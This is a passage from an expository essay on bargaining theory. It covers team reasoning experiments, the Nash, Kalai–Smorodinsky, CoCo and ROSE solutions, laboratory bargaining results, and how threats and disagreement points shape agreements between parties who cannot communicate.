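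Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but players in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Bardsley and colleagues suspect that the other games in the session caused the difference. In Amsterdam, those games had labels with an obvious odd one out, which may have put players in the habit of looking for one. Overall, the researchers found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other, but the Nottingham support must come from the games in which every match paid the same.

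Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose ran a different test in 2008, with payoff tables that gave people more numbers to compare. They found some team reasoning, but on Sugden's reading of the data, a large share of players either chose at random or responded as if their partner did. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, suggest that the tables were too hard. If so, the result shows how people behave when they have stopped thinking about the other player, and is weak evidence about how they coordinate when they can follow the game.

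Their own games were simpler, with three possible matches and no payoff for a mismatch. Two of the matches were mirror images of each other, so players had no way to agree on one. The third was always best for the team. Level-k theory also predicted the third match in some games but not in others. The researchers tested three conjectures about what discourages team reasoning: a conflict over which match is best, a team solution that pays the players unequally, and a team solution that looks worse than each alternative taken alone.

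Neither theory succeeded across all the games. The results supported the conjectures about unequal pay and about solutions that look worse than the alternatives. Both effects appear in the games described in the previous section. When the alternatives paid (10, 9) and (9, 10), few players chose a match paying (9, 8), but most chose one paying (9, 9). The (9, 8) match is no more equal than the alternatives, and (10, 9) is better for both players. The (9, 9) match is equal, and neither alternative is better for both players.

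Other evidence favours team reasoning more clearly. In a 2017 experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and Aljaž Ule, players could also earn something from a mismatch, and the researchers chose these payoffs so that level-k players would miss the best outcome for the team. Faillo and colleagues report that the results supported team reasoning. But they doubt that any single theory will explain how people coordinate, because the same people seem to reason differently in different games. This makes coordinating without communication harder, because each party also has to guess which kind of reasoning the situation will prompt in the other.

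### What the team maximises

How the team combines the two players' payoffs into *U* hardly matters in Hi-Lo, where the payoffs are always equal, but it matters a great deal when the players want different deals. Bacharach assumes that *U* rises with each player's payoff and treats the players symmetrically. Faillo and colleagues apply this assumption to money, but utilities have no common unit, so treating the players symmetrically has no fixed meaning when the payoffs are utilities.

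In *Team Reasoning and Intentional Cooperation for Mutual Benefit*, Sugden (2014) drops the common utility function and has team members aim at their common interests instead, which avoids comparing one person's gains with another's. But if several deals each make everyone better off, they all serve the common interest, and the members still have to pick one.

Virtual bargaining tries to specify more directly what the team should do. Misyak and Chater (2014) proposed it in *Virtual bargaining* because the Nash equilibrium sometimes allows too many outcomes and sometimes misses good ones. Each party works out what they would have agreed if they had been able to talk, and then acts as if they had agreed it. Chater (2014) describes this as a type of team reasoning in which the team does what its members would have agreed in a bargain. In Hi-Lo, Bill would suggest High and Jack would agree, so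 both choose High.

When their interests conflict, the parties have to imagine the same conversation. Suppose two people must each claim part of a pie, and each imagines the alternating offers in Rubinstein's model, with a tenth of the pie lost in every round of delay. The first to propose gets about 53 per cent. If each imagines going first, their claims add up to more than the whole pie and both get nothing. In *Unwritten rules*, Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) say that the result of the discussion is obvious to the participants, but that "a theory will be required, of course, to explain what is obvious". A bargaining solution is a theory of what bargainers would agree to.

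Karpus and Radzvilas, in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, instead redefine the team's goal in terms of mutual advantage. One could measure mutual advantage without comparing utilities directly by taking each player's gain as a fraction of the largest gain available to that player, then ranking each deal by the smaller of the two fractions. Rescaling a player's utilities doesn't change these fractions. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard bargaining solution, uses the same fractions, and other rules that are also unaffected by rescaling give different answers.

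Suppose Bill and Jack can match on any of three deals and get nothing if they fail to match. Bill's best possible gain is 10 and Jack's is 14.

| Gains (Bill, Jack) | Sum | Sum if Jack's numbers are tripled | Product | Smaller fraction of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 | **18** | 34 | **80** | 0.57 |
| 6, 11 | 17 | 39 | 66 | **0.60** |
| 1, 14 | 15 | **43** | 14 | 0.10 |

The sum is highest for the first deal or the third, depending on the scale we use for Jack's utilities. On any scale, the product, which the Nash solution maximises, is highest for the first deal, and the smaller fraction is highest for the second. Each of these measures could serve as the team's *U* and as a plausible theory of what Bill and Jack would have agreed. If Bill goes by the product and Jack by the smaller fraction, Bill writes down the first deal and Jack the second. Both get nothing, although each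 asked what they should do together and then did his part of the answer.

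## Dividing 100 units: the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The two measures that led Bill and Jack to different deals come from the two best-known bargaining solutions, which are rules that pick one outcome for any feasible set and disagreement point. The 100-unit problem shows how much the outcomes they pick can differ. Two parties, A and B, can bring about (100, 0), (50, 50), (0, 50), (0, 0) or any lottery over these, where the first number is A's payoff. Without a deal they get (0, 0). This is like sharing 100 units of something when B has no use for more than 50.

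The Pareto frontier is the straight line from (50, 50) to (100, 0). On this line, A gets between 50 and 100, and the two payoffs add up to 100.

### Four rules for picking a point

The Nash solution maximises (*a* − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*b* − *d*<sub>B</sub>), where *a* and *b* are the parties' payoffs and the *d*s are what they get without a deal. Here both *d*s are zero, so the product is *ab*. It is 1,600 at (80, 20), 2,400 at (60, 40) and 2,500 at (50, 50), which is as far as B's limit allows. The Nash solution is therefore (50, 50). In effect, the rule compares percentage changes in the parties' gains. Moving from (60, 40) to (50, 50) reduces A's gain by a sixth but raises B's by a quarter.

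The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B. So *a*/100 must equal *b*/50, and A gets twice as much as B. On the frontier, this happens at about (66.7, 33.3), where each party gets two-thirds of its largest possible gain.

A rule of equal gains picks (50, 50). A rule that maximises the sum can't choose at all, because the sum is 100 everywhere on the frontier. But both of these rules depend on the units, so doubling B's numbers changes what they pick:

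| Rule | Deal picked | Deal picked after doubling B's numbers, in the original units |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (largest product) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (equal fractions of best gain) | (66.7, 33.3) | (66.7, 33.3) |
| Equal gains | (50, 50) | (66.7, 33.3) |
| Largest sum | Anything from (50, 50) to (100, 0) | (50, 50) |

After the doubling, equal gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky agree, since each party's best gain is now 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution amounts to equal gains on a scale where each party's best gain counts as 1. If we halve B's numbers instead, the sum is highest at (100, 0), where B gains nothing. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that maximising the sum doesn't usually count as a bargaining solution, because it can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal.

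### Why Nash's conditions lead to the product

Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four of these conditions:

- The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Changing the zero point or the unit of either party's utilities doesn't change which deal the solution picks.
- If the solution picks some deal from a large feasible set, it still picks that deal when other deals become unavailable. This is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

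These conditions force (50, 50). If B had no limit, (0, 100) would also be possible and the two positions would be interchangeable, so the solution would be (50, 50), the only frontier outcome with equal gains. Restoring B's limit rules out every outcome that gives B more than 50, but (50, 50) is still available, so by independence it is still the solution. On this view, the limit shouldn't matter because it removes only outcomes that would not have been chosen anyway.

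Nash turns this into a general proof by choosing units so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible outcome (*p*, *q*) can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could put a small probability *e* on it and the rest on (1, 1), which would raise the product by about *e*(*p* + *q* − 2), so (1, 1) would not have had the largest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger set that is symmetric between the parties and has the line where gains add up to 2 as its edge. The first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and independence makes it the solution for the original one.

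This proof relies mainly on independence, which is also the hardest condition to defend. Nash argues that two people who would agree on a deal from the larger set should also be willing to agree beforehand not to consider certain other deals. They would then face the smaller set, so the two problems should have the same answer.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

A might reply that the limit on B is relevant. A could hope for 100 units and B for only 50, so an equal split gives B everything he could hope for and A only half. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced independence with a condition called monotonicity and kept Nash's other conditions. Suppose the feasible set grows so that, whatever A gets, B can get at least as much as before, while A's best possible gain stays the same. Monotonicity requires that B not end up with less.

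Nash's solution can violate this. If we add the outcome (100, 40) to the 100-unit problem, every earlier outcome stays available, and B can now get more than before whenever A gets more than 50. But the product of the payoffs is now largest at (100, 40), where it is 4,000, so Nash's solution cuts B's payoff from 50 to 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (85.7, 42.9), which raises B's payoff from 33.3. A defender of Nash could reply that A would now have to give up 50 units to give B back his 10, which is a good reason for B to give way. That may well be right, but B still loses because his own options improved.

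The proof that monotonicity leads to equal fractions starts with a smaller set of outcomes than the full problem, whereas Nash's starts with a larger one. If each party's payoff is measured as a fraction of its best gain, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (2/3, 2/3). The smaller set contains only the outcomes (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3) and lotteries over them. It is symmetric between the parties, so each gets 2/3. Restoring the rest of the 100-unit problem changes neither party's best gain, so monotonicity guarantees each of them at least 2/3. Since (2/3, 2/3) is on the frontier, neither can get more without the other getting less.

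Removing options affects the two solutions very differently. Suppose that A can no longer get more than 80. The Nash solution stays at (50, 50), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (66.7, 33.3) to about (61.5, 38.5), even though (66.7, 33.3) is still available. It moves because A's best possible gain has fallen. Removing (100, 0) and every lottery that includes it is a less informative test. The Nash solution again stays at (50, 50), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has to move there because no other point is left on the frontier.

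Adopting both independence and monotonicity can't resolve the disagreement. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch considers solutions that are efficient, treat the parties alike and ignore changes of units. Of these, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity, so no solution of this kind satisfies both. A weaker requirement, midpoint domination, gives each of two parties at least half its best gain. In the 100-unit problem, it rules out giving the first party more than 75 units, but both solutions satisfy it.

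People often describe the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as fairer, since it rewards a party for having better options. Treutlein disagrees. He thinks fairness between two parties means splitting the gains equally, or in line with differences in power, and that an equal split makes sense only if they have a common currency. Parties may well disagree about what is fair, which raises the separate problem of what happens when they apply different rules.

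### Claims when the total is slightly uncertain

Nash also modelled bargaining as a game between self-interested players and reached the same result. The published version of his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) uses the demand game, where every exact division is an equilibrium, as in the ten-slice pie example. To choose among these equilibria, Nash made the players slightly unsure which claims are compatible, then let this uncertainty shrink towards zero.

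Suppose A and B both think the total is about 100, with bell-curve uncertainty and a standard deviation of one unit, and B's limit is still exactly 50. Raising either player's claim by one unit increases the chance of failure by the same amount, but the player with the larger claim loses more if they fail. If A claims 70 and B claims 28, the extra risk reduces A's expected gain by two and a half times as much as B's. So if B has no reason to change his claim, A should lower his. The claims must therefore be equal in equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is for each player to claim about 48.8. Those claims are compatible more than 99 per cent of the time. As the uncertainty shrinks, both claims approach 50.

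If the frontier were curved, or if giving A one more unit reduced B's share by more or less than one unit, the same reasoning would lead to the outcome where the product of the two players' claims is largest. A player who raises his claim by one per cent risks losing all of it. At an equilibrium, a one per cent increase by either player must therefore add the same risk. Where the product is largest, one per cent more for A means one per cent less for B.

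The kind of uncertainty matters, however. Suppose both players think every total from 95 to 105 units is equally likely. Claims of 85 and 10 are then an equilibrium, as are claims of 47.5 each. Neither player gains by claiming less, because the claims are already certain to be compatible, or by claiming more, because the added risk outweighs the extra units. The argument works only if the risk grows gradually from almost nothing, and that may not be true for two parties who are slightly unsure of the total.

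### Offers and counter-offers

Ariel Rubinstein's alternating offers provide the other main argument from self-interest. Suppose again that *d*, the fraction left after each round of delay, is 0.9. If A goes first in the 100-unit problem, he proposes (55, 45). B could refuse and propose a deal that gives him 50 a round later, but that is worth only 45 now, so he accepts. If B goes first, he keeps 50 and has to offer A at least 49.5, which is what A's 55 would be worth after a delay.

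The outcomes (55, 45) and (49.5, 50) have the same product, 2,475, because in either proposal the responding party gets *d* times what he would get by making his own. If A's proposal gives A *a* and B's proposal gives B *b*, the two proposals are (*a*, *db*) and (*da*, *b*), and both have the product *dab*. As *d* approaches 1 and delay reduces the payoffs less, the proposals move closer together. The outcome with the largest product always lies between them, so they converge on it. With *d* at 0.99, A's opening proposal is (50.5, 49.5).

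Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved a general version of this result in 1986. As Treutlein describes it, the model can replace impatience with a small chance that talks break down after each refusal, and the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that chance approaches zero.

This argument holds only if the parties are equally patient. If B discounts delay at twice A's rate, the limit is the outcome that maximises *a*²*b*. In the 100-unit problem, that is (66.7, 33.3), the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although the calculation doesn't use either party's largest possible gain. Rules that weight the parties differently meet all of Nash's conditions except equal treatment, so two people who use the Nash solution must still agree that neither deserves extra weight.

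### Which arguments survive without offers

Silent parties can only imagine the offers in Rubinstein's model and, as with the pie, they claim too much if each imagines going first. Even when *d* is 0.99, their claims exceed the total by half a unit, so they get nothing if incompatible claims earn nothing. Their claims add up to the total only in the limit as *d* approaches 1, where it no longer matters who goes first.

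The demand game looks more promising because its players already don't communicate. But the argument assumes that they share the same uncertainty about the total and that each can work out what the other will claim. It also requires something like Bill and Jack's clerk to make incompatible claims fail, and Alice and Bob have no clerk. Treutlein says that existing models of this kind cover only causal bargaining, and hopes that a theory of acausal bargaining would give similar results.

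Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, treats bargaining as a single decision by two people who each have beliefs about what the other will choose, and derives the Nash solution from three conditions on those beliefs. Anbar and Kalai proposed a related model in 1978. In a simple version of the idea, A thinks B is equally likely to claim anything from 0 to 50. If A claims *a*, which is at least 50, the claims are compatible with probability (100 − *a*)/50. A's claim is then worth *a*(100 − *a*)/50 on average, which is the Nash product divided by 50, so he should claim 50. If B thinks A is equally likely to claim anything from 0 to 100, he should claim 50 too. Their claims match without any communication, but each is wrong to think the other is choosing at random. If A realizes this, he loses the belief that led him to claim 50, but he still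 has no reason to change his claim.

The argument from conditions is the easiest to apply to bargaining without communication, since two people can check a proof separately. Parties who can't talk have more reason to ignore changes of units, because they can't agree on a conversion rate. But Nash's defence of independence is weaker for them, because it relies on the parties agreeing to set some deals aside, and they can't do that without talking. Each could still prefer a rule whose result stays the same when unselected deals are removed.

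Treutlein favours the axiomatic approach for a different reason. Agents who rely on their similarity need a rule that other agents are likely to find independently, and he expects a simple rule with plausible axioms to be easier to find. He suggests the Nash solution, but admits that this is an informal judgement about psychology. It is still an open question whether there is any rule that such agents would be likely to find independently.

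In the 100-unit problem, parties who cannot communicate also have a practical reason to choose (50, 50). If the four listed outcomes are the only ones available without a lottery, (66.7, 33.3) requires a one-in-three chance of (100, 0) and a two-in-three chance of (50, 50). Without a random device that both can see, each party has to draw separately. Their draws match five times in nine. If they get nothing the rest of the time, they average 33.3 and 22.2, which is worse for both than (50, 50).

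The choice of rule matters much less to Alice and Bob. Under the Nash solution, each of them spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same figures to that precision. Their best gains are very different here (2.5 for Alice and 1.31 for Bob), but under the Nash solution each happens to get just over half of their own best gain.

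### How people divide in the laboratory

People who can talk to each other don't follow either solution consistently. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a test from the mid-1970s in which Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had 30 pairs of students bargain face to face, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the pairs divided a dollar with no further restrictions, and all ten took 50 cents each. In the second, which resembles the 100-unit problem, one player could receive no more than 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that player 37.5 cents and the other 62.5, but all ten pairs again split the dollar equally. Both independence and a simple preference for equal shares would predict this result.

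The third condition separated these two explanations. The students divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. If money is a fair measure of utility, the difference in chip value is only a change of units, and both solutions give each player 30 chips. But all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player who earned one cent per chip and 20 to the other, so that each earned 40 cents.

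A defender of Nash could object that people's utilities may not be proportional to money. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this problem by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. If winning his own prize counts as 1 and losing as 0, a player's utility is his share of the tickets, whatever his attitude to risk. Changing his prize changes only the zero point and unit of his utility for money, which shouldn't affect how the players divide the tickets.

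The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, while in eight pairs each player knew only his own. The figures below are player 1's tickets minus player 2's:

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Player 2's limit | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal expected money | Result when both knew both prizes | Result when each knew only his own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
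| $1, $1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost equally in all four games, as Nash's theory predicts. When players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got more tickets. In theory, this knowledge should have made no difference, since players in both conditions knew each other's chances of winning and therefore each other's utilities. According to Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, a fundamental assumption of much of game theory is that a game's structure contains all the information that matters. These results are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

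The results from players who knew only their own prizes seem to support Nash, but these players may have just been splitting the tickets equally. Roth and Malouf tested this in 1982 by having 46 pairs divide chips. In some games, player 1 could have up to 150 chips but player 2 only 75, because each chip for player 2 used up two of player 1's. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would both give them 75 and 37.5 chips, a difference of 37.5. The pairs who knew only the value of their own chips mostly took 50 each, and the average difference was between 2 and 7.3. So even when players couldn't compare money, they equalised the chips, which they could both see. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, considered the questions that bargaining experiments raise for the theory still unresolved.

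This preference for equality has limits, though. Roth and Malouf describe a game with the same shape as the 100-unit problem, in which two players with equal prizes could share up to 90 tickets, but player 2 could have no more than 40. Ten of the 19 pairs chose (50, 40), which is the Nash solution, and only one chose the equal split, (40, 40). No pair gave player 1 as many as the 62 tickets he would get under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Four pairs failed to agree, although they had eight minutes to exchange messages and offers. In another game, where (60, 30) was the only outcome on the frontier, all 19 pairs agreed, 17 of them on (60, 30).

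## A deal under threat: choosing the disagreement point

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both measure each party's gains from the disagreement point. The 100-unit problem fixes this point at (0, 0), but silent parties may have to work it out for themselves, and it can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose B would lose 100 units without a deal. The Nash solution then maximises *a*(*b* + 100), which is highest at (100, 0) instead of (50, 50), so B's only gain from the deal is avoiding the loss.

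### What "no deal" means for parties who never meet

If a buyer and a seller in a bazaar can't agree on a price, the buyer goes to the next shop. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, treat this as the simplest case, because each party's disagreement payoff is what it can get elsewhere. They think such cases are exceptional. Neighbouring countries and rival firms still affect each other after talks fail, so what each gets without a deal depends on what both do next.

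In Esteban and Sákovics's main example, two siblings inherit €10. If they fight over it, lawyers will take €7, leaving €2 for the sibling with the better lawyer and €1 for the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both split the €7 saved by not fighting equally, so the siblings get €5.50 and €4.50. Esteban and Sákovics object that the stronger sibling's advantage shouldn't disappear once the two have secured their €2 and €1. They could still fight over the remaining €7, and the stronger sibling would again expect twice as much as the weaker. Repeating this argument until nothing is left to fight over gives them €6.67 and €3.33. The siblings could work through these steps without talking, but each would need to know how a fight over any given sum would end.

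Parties to an acausal trade cannot break off talks or turn to another trading partner, so Treutlein says it is unclear what their disagreement point should be. One natural candidate is the selfish optimum, in which each does what is best by its own values and ignores the other. For Alice and Bob, this means spending everything on their own goals, which gives Alice 10 and Bob about 3.16. But an agent that can work out the terms of a deal can also work out how those terms depend on what it would do without one, and it may then plan to do something other than its selfish optimum if there is no deal.

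### Nash's threat game

In 1953, Nash extended his theory to threats by adding a stage before the demand game described in the previous section. In this first stage, each player chooses a threat, the action he will take if their claims are incompatible. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then expect to reach the Nash solution measured from there. Each therefore chooses his threat for its effect on the deal, even if he would hate to carry it out. The threat point is the disagreement point that results when neither player could get a better deal by changing only his own threat.

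Treutlein gives an example in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Player 1 gets one more from Bottom than from Top whatever player 2 does, so he plays Bottom. Player 2's best reply is Middle, so the only Nash equilibrium pays (3, 3). With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4), and each player gains 1.

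Player 2 can do better by threatening to play Right. Carrying out this threat would lower his own payoff by only 1, from 3 to 2, but would lower player 1's by 6. Player 1 can't protect himself, because his only other choice, Top, would leave him with −4. The threat point is therefore (−3, 2). Measured from this point, the product of the players' gains is 7 × 2 = 14 at (4, 4) and 5 × 3 = 15 at (2, 5). The product is highest, at about 15.1, if they choose (2, 5) with probability three-quarters and (4, 4) otherwise.

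This lottery's expected payoffs are (2.5, 4.75). (Treutlein prints the deal as (5.5, 2.75), which are the players' gains over the threat point.) Player 1 gets less than the 3 he would get if both players ignored the possibility of a deal, but more than he would get if he refused and player 2 carried out the threat.

Nash also derived this result from conditions that a solution should meet. Treutlein lists two that concern threats. The first is that taking away some of a player's strategies can't make him better off. The second is that, for each player, both players can be limited to one strategy each without making that player better off. Much of the later disagreement is about whether to accept the first condition, even though it seems harmless.

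The threat game assumes that player 2 would play Right if the deal failed, even though he would then prefer Middle. Treutlein doubts that people can usually commit to such threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Agents who never meet can't rely on repeated meetings or contracts, but an updateless agent might carry out its threat anyway.

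Treutlein also thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to coercion, and so not measure their gains from the outcome where threats are carried out. Threats should matter even less among agents who cooperate only because they are similar, since none of them makes an explicit threat. But the theory doesn't rule threats out. Treutlein proves that the Nash solution measured from the threat point is a dependency equilibrium, the type of shared belief that can support acausal cooperation. If each player believes that refusing the deal would mean facing the other's threat, both do best by accepting.

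### The CoCo value

Threats are easier to analyse when the players can pay each other and value every outcome in money. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) show that if two such players also know each other's payoffs, all the major solutions that let players choose their threats give the same answer. These include solutions by Nash, Harsanyi, Selten and Raiffa. Kalai and Kalai call this answer the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value.

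To find it, they split the game into two parts. In the shared part, both players get the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the opposed part, each gets half the difference between his own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the parts together restores the original payoffs. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives an example, in which A chooses Top or Bottom and B chooses Left or Right:

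| Choices | Payoffs (A, B) | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Top, Right | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Bottom, Left | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Bottom, Right | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

The best outcome in the shared part gives each player 340. In the opposed part, A does best with Bottom, and B then limits his loss to 100 by playing Right. The CoCo value is therefore 340 + 100 = 440 for A and 340 − 100 = 240 for B. To get these payoffs, they play Bottom and Left, which pays A 600 and B 80, and A gives B 160.

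The threat game leads to the same figures. Without a deal, the players would choose Bottom and Right and get 300 and 100. A deal raises their total from 400 to 680, and they split the extra 280 equally. In this game, they would also choose Bottom and Right out of self-interest, so neither gains by threatening anything worse.

That changes if B acquires a weapon. Suppose he can destroy $400 of A's money at no cost to himself, whatever else either of them does. Without a deal, A would end up with −$100 and B with $100. Those amounts sum to zero, so the whole $680 is now a gain from agreeing. Splitting that gain equally makes the CoCo value $240 for A and $440 for B. B never uses the weapon, but having it earns him $200. In general, a threat raises the threatener's payoff by half the difference between what carrying it out would cost the victim and what it would cost the threatener.

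In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor's main complaint is that if everyone divides gains by the CoCo value, they all have a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting other people. If someone has an option they don't care about, and another person would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the CoCo value awards the option's owner a $500 payment.

Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from five conditions, so avoiding this result means giving up one of them. Diffractor would drop the condition that having more options never makes a player worse off, which is essentially Nash's condition about taking strategies away. Diffractor's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Giving that driver a steering wheel makes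 him worse off, because the opponent can now demand that he swerve some of the time. Similarly, someone might pay to avoid harm from a person who can't help causing it, but refuse to pay a person who could choose not to cause it.

Diffractor's first alternative was to use a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, even if talks fail. The players would then split any further gains equally. But a game can have many correlated equilibria, so the players would have to bargain over which one to use. Players in separate places may also have no shared signal.

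A reader of the post objected that threats shouldn't be ruled out just because nobody would want to carry them out, since an updateless agent might do so anyway. Another suggestion from the comments was to use whatever actually happens when bargaining fails as the disagreement point. But parties who always agree never find out what that is, and parties who can't observe each other wouldn't find out even if bargaining failed.

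The CoCo value is harder to extend to more than two players. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value to games* (2019) shows that adding a mild condition about players who make no difference to the game makes Kalai and Kalai's five conditions inconsistent. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) derives a value for any number of players from a different list of conditions. This value also accounts for threats, and it matches Kalai and Kalai's solution when there are two players.

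### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which averages the results of giving each player the initiative. The player with the initiative settles on an action first, and the other responds. The first player has to assume that the second will do whatever is best for himself unless the first compensates him for doing something else. The first player can't threaten to hurt the second for refusing to do as he wishes.

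In the example above, suppose A has the initiative and chooses Bottom. B's selfish response is Right, which pays him 100. A would rather have Left, which pays B 80, so A gives B $20 to make up the difference and ends up with 580.

If B has the initiative, he does best by settling on Right. A's selfish response is Bottom, which gives A $300. B can pay A $60 to choose Top instead, which leaves A with $300 and B with $140. But the players can raise their total to $680 by switching to Bottom and Left. A offers B the same $140 for agreeing and keeps $540. Averaging the two cases gives $560 for A and $120 for B.

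| | Original game (A, B) | B can also destroy $400 of A's money |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 440, 240 | 240, 440 |
| ROSE value | 560, 120 | 560, 120 |

The weapon doesn't help B because it lowers all of A's payoffs equally. If B has the initiative and plans to use it, A will settle for $400 less, but there is also $400 less to share. The ROSE values are "threat-resistant" only in the sense of Diffractor's theorem, which covers every case of this kind. They stay the same if we give each player the power to destroy up to a fixed amount of any other player's payoff, at no cost and alongside any action. The amounts can be as large as we like and can differ between players.

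The theorem doesn't cover conditional threats, which harm the other player only if he responds in the wrong way. Suppose B gets a new version of Right that cuts A's payoff from 300 to 0 if A responds with Bottom, but changes nothing if A responds with Top. A's best selfish response is now Top, which pays 240, so B no longer has to pay him to choose it. With the initiative, B gets 200 instead of 140. The ROSE value becomes 530 for A and 150 for B, so the threat earns B $30. A harsher punishment wouldn't earn B more, because cutting A's payoff to 240 would have been enough.

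Under the ROSE value, a threatener therefore still benefits from conditional threats, but how much he benefits depends on what he gains from the response and no longer on how much he could hurt the victim. Diffractor has since claimed to have a different rule that provably avoids this weakness, but said it still needs a lot of work.

When the players can't pay each other, Diffractor uses the slope of the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate. In the 100-unit problem, each unit that B gives up is worth one unit to A. A claims 100 if he has the initiative, and B claims 50 if he has it, which leaves 50 for A. The average is (75, 25), a third answer to the problem besides (50, 50) and (66.7, 33.3). This answer stays the same if B would lose 100 units without a deal, although the Nash solution then gives B nothing. The disagreement point affects the ROSE solution only by limiting what one party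 can demand before the other would rather have no deal.

This is attractive for parties who have trouble identifying a disagreement point, but one problem can have several ROSE points. At a ROSE point, both parties fall equally short of their best outcomes, if we convert between their units at the frontier's exchange rate there. Suppose A and B can reach (0, 10), (5, 8), (8, 5), (10, 0) or any lottery over these, and get (0, 0) without a deal. At (6.5, 6.5), each is 3.5 short and the rate is one for one. At (5, 8), A is 5 short and B is 2 short. Between (0, 10) and (5, 8), A gains five units for every two that B gives up, so these shortfalls are equal at that rate, and (5, 8) is a ROSE point too. (8, 5) is also a ROSE point, by symmetry.

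The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick only (6.5, 6.5) here, but the ROSE solution allows several points, so two silent parties who both adopted it could still prepare for different deals. Diffractor prefers to treat the choice among ROSE points as a new bargaining problem and solve it the same way. Each party gets 5 at its worst ROSE point, and with (5, 5) as the new disagreement point, the only ROSE point is (6.5, 6.5). In other problems, each round may only narrow the range, and Diffractor calls the method imperfectly specified.

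### When is a threat an offer?

One reader objected to the ROSE value with a story about a baker. Bob has baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice should pay him one cent, since that is enough to make him prefer giving it to her. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way.

The same reader suggested that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice knows she will want the loaf, she would commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. These prices cover Bob's costs, but he still makes only about a cent on average, however much Alice likes bread. Parties who can't communicate can't make this call, but two updateless agents might act as if they had, by following the policies they would have chosen before Bob bought the flour.

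The baker's loaf has the same structure as the weapon that the ROSE value is meant to make worthless. Suppose the loaf is worth $1,000 to Alice and the weapon would do her $1,000 of damage. Bob can leave her with 0 or 1,000 using the loaf, and with −1,000 or 0 using the weapon, and in neither case does he care which. The two cases differ only in that Alice's payoffs are all 1,000 higher with the loaf. A rule that ignores the zero point of her utilities must therefore award Bob the same payment for providing the loaf as for leaving the weapon unused. The CoCo value gives him $500 in each case, and the ROSE value gives him about a cent.

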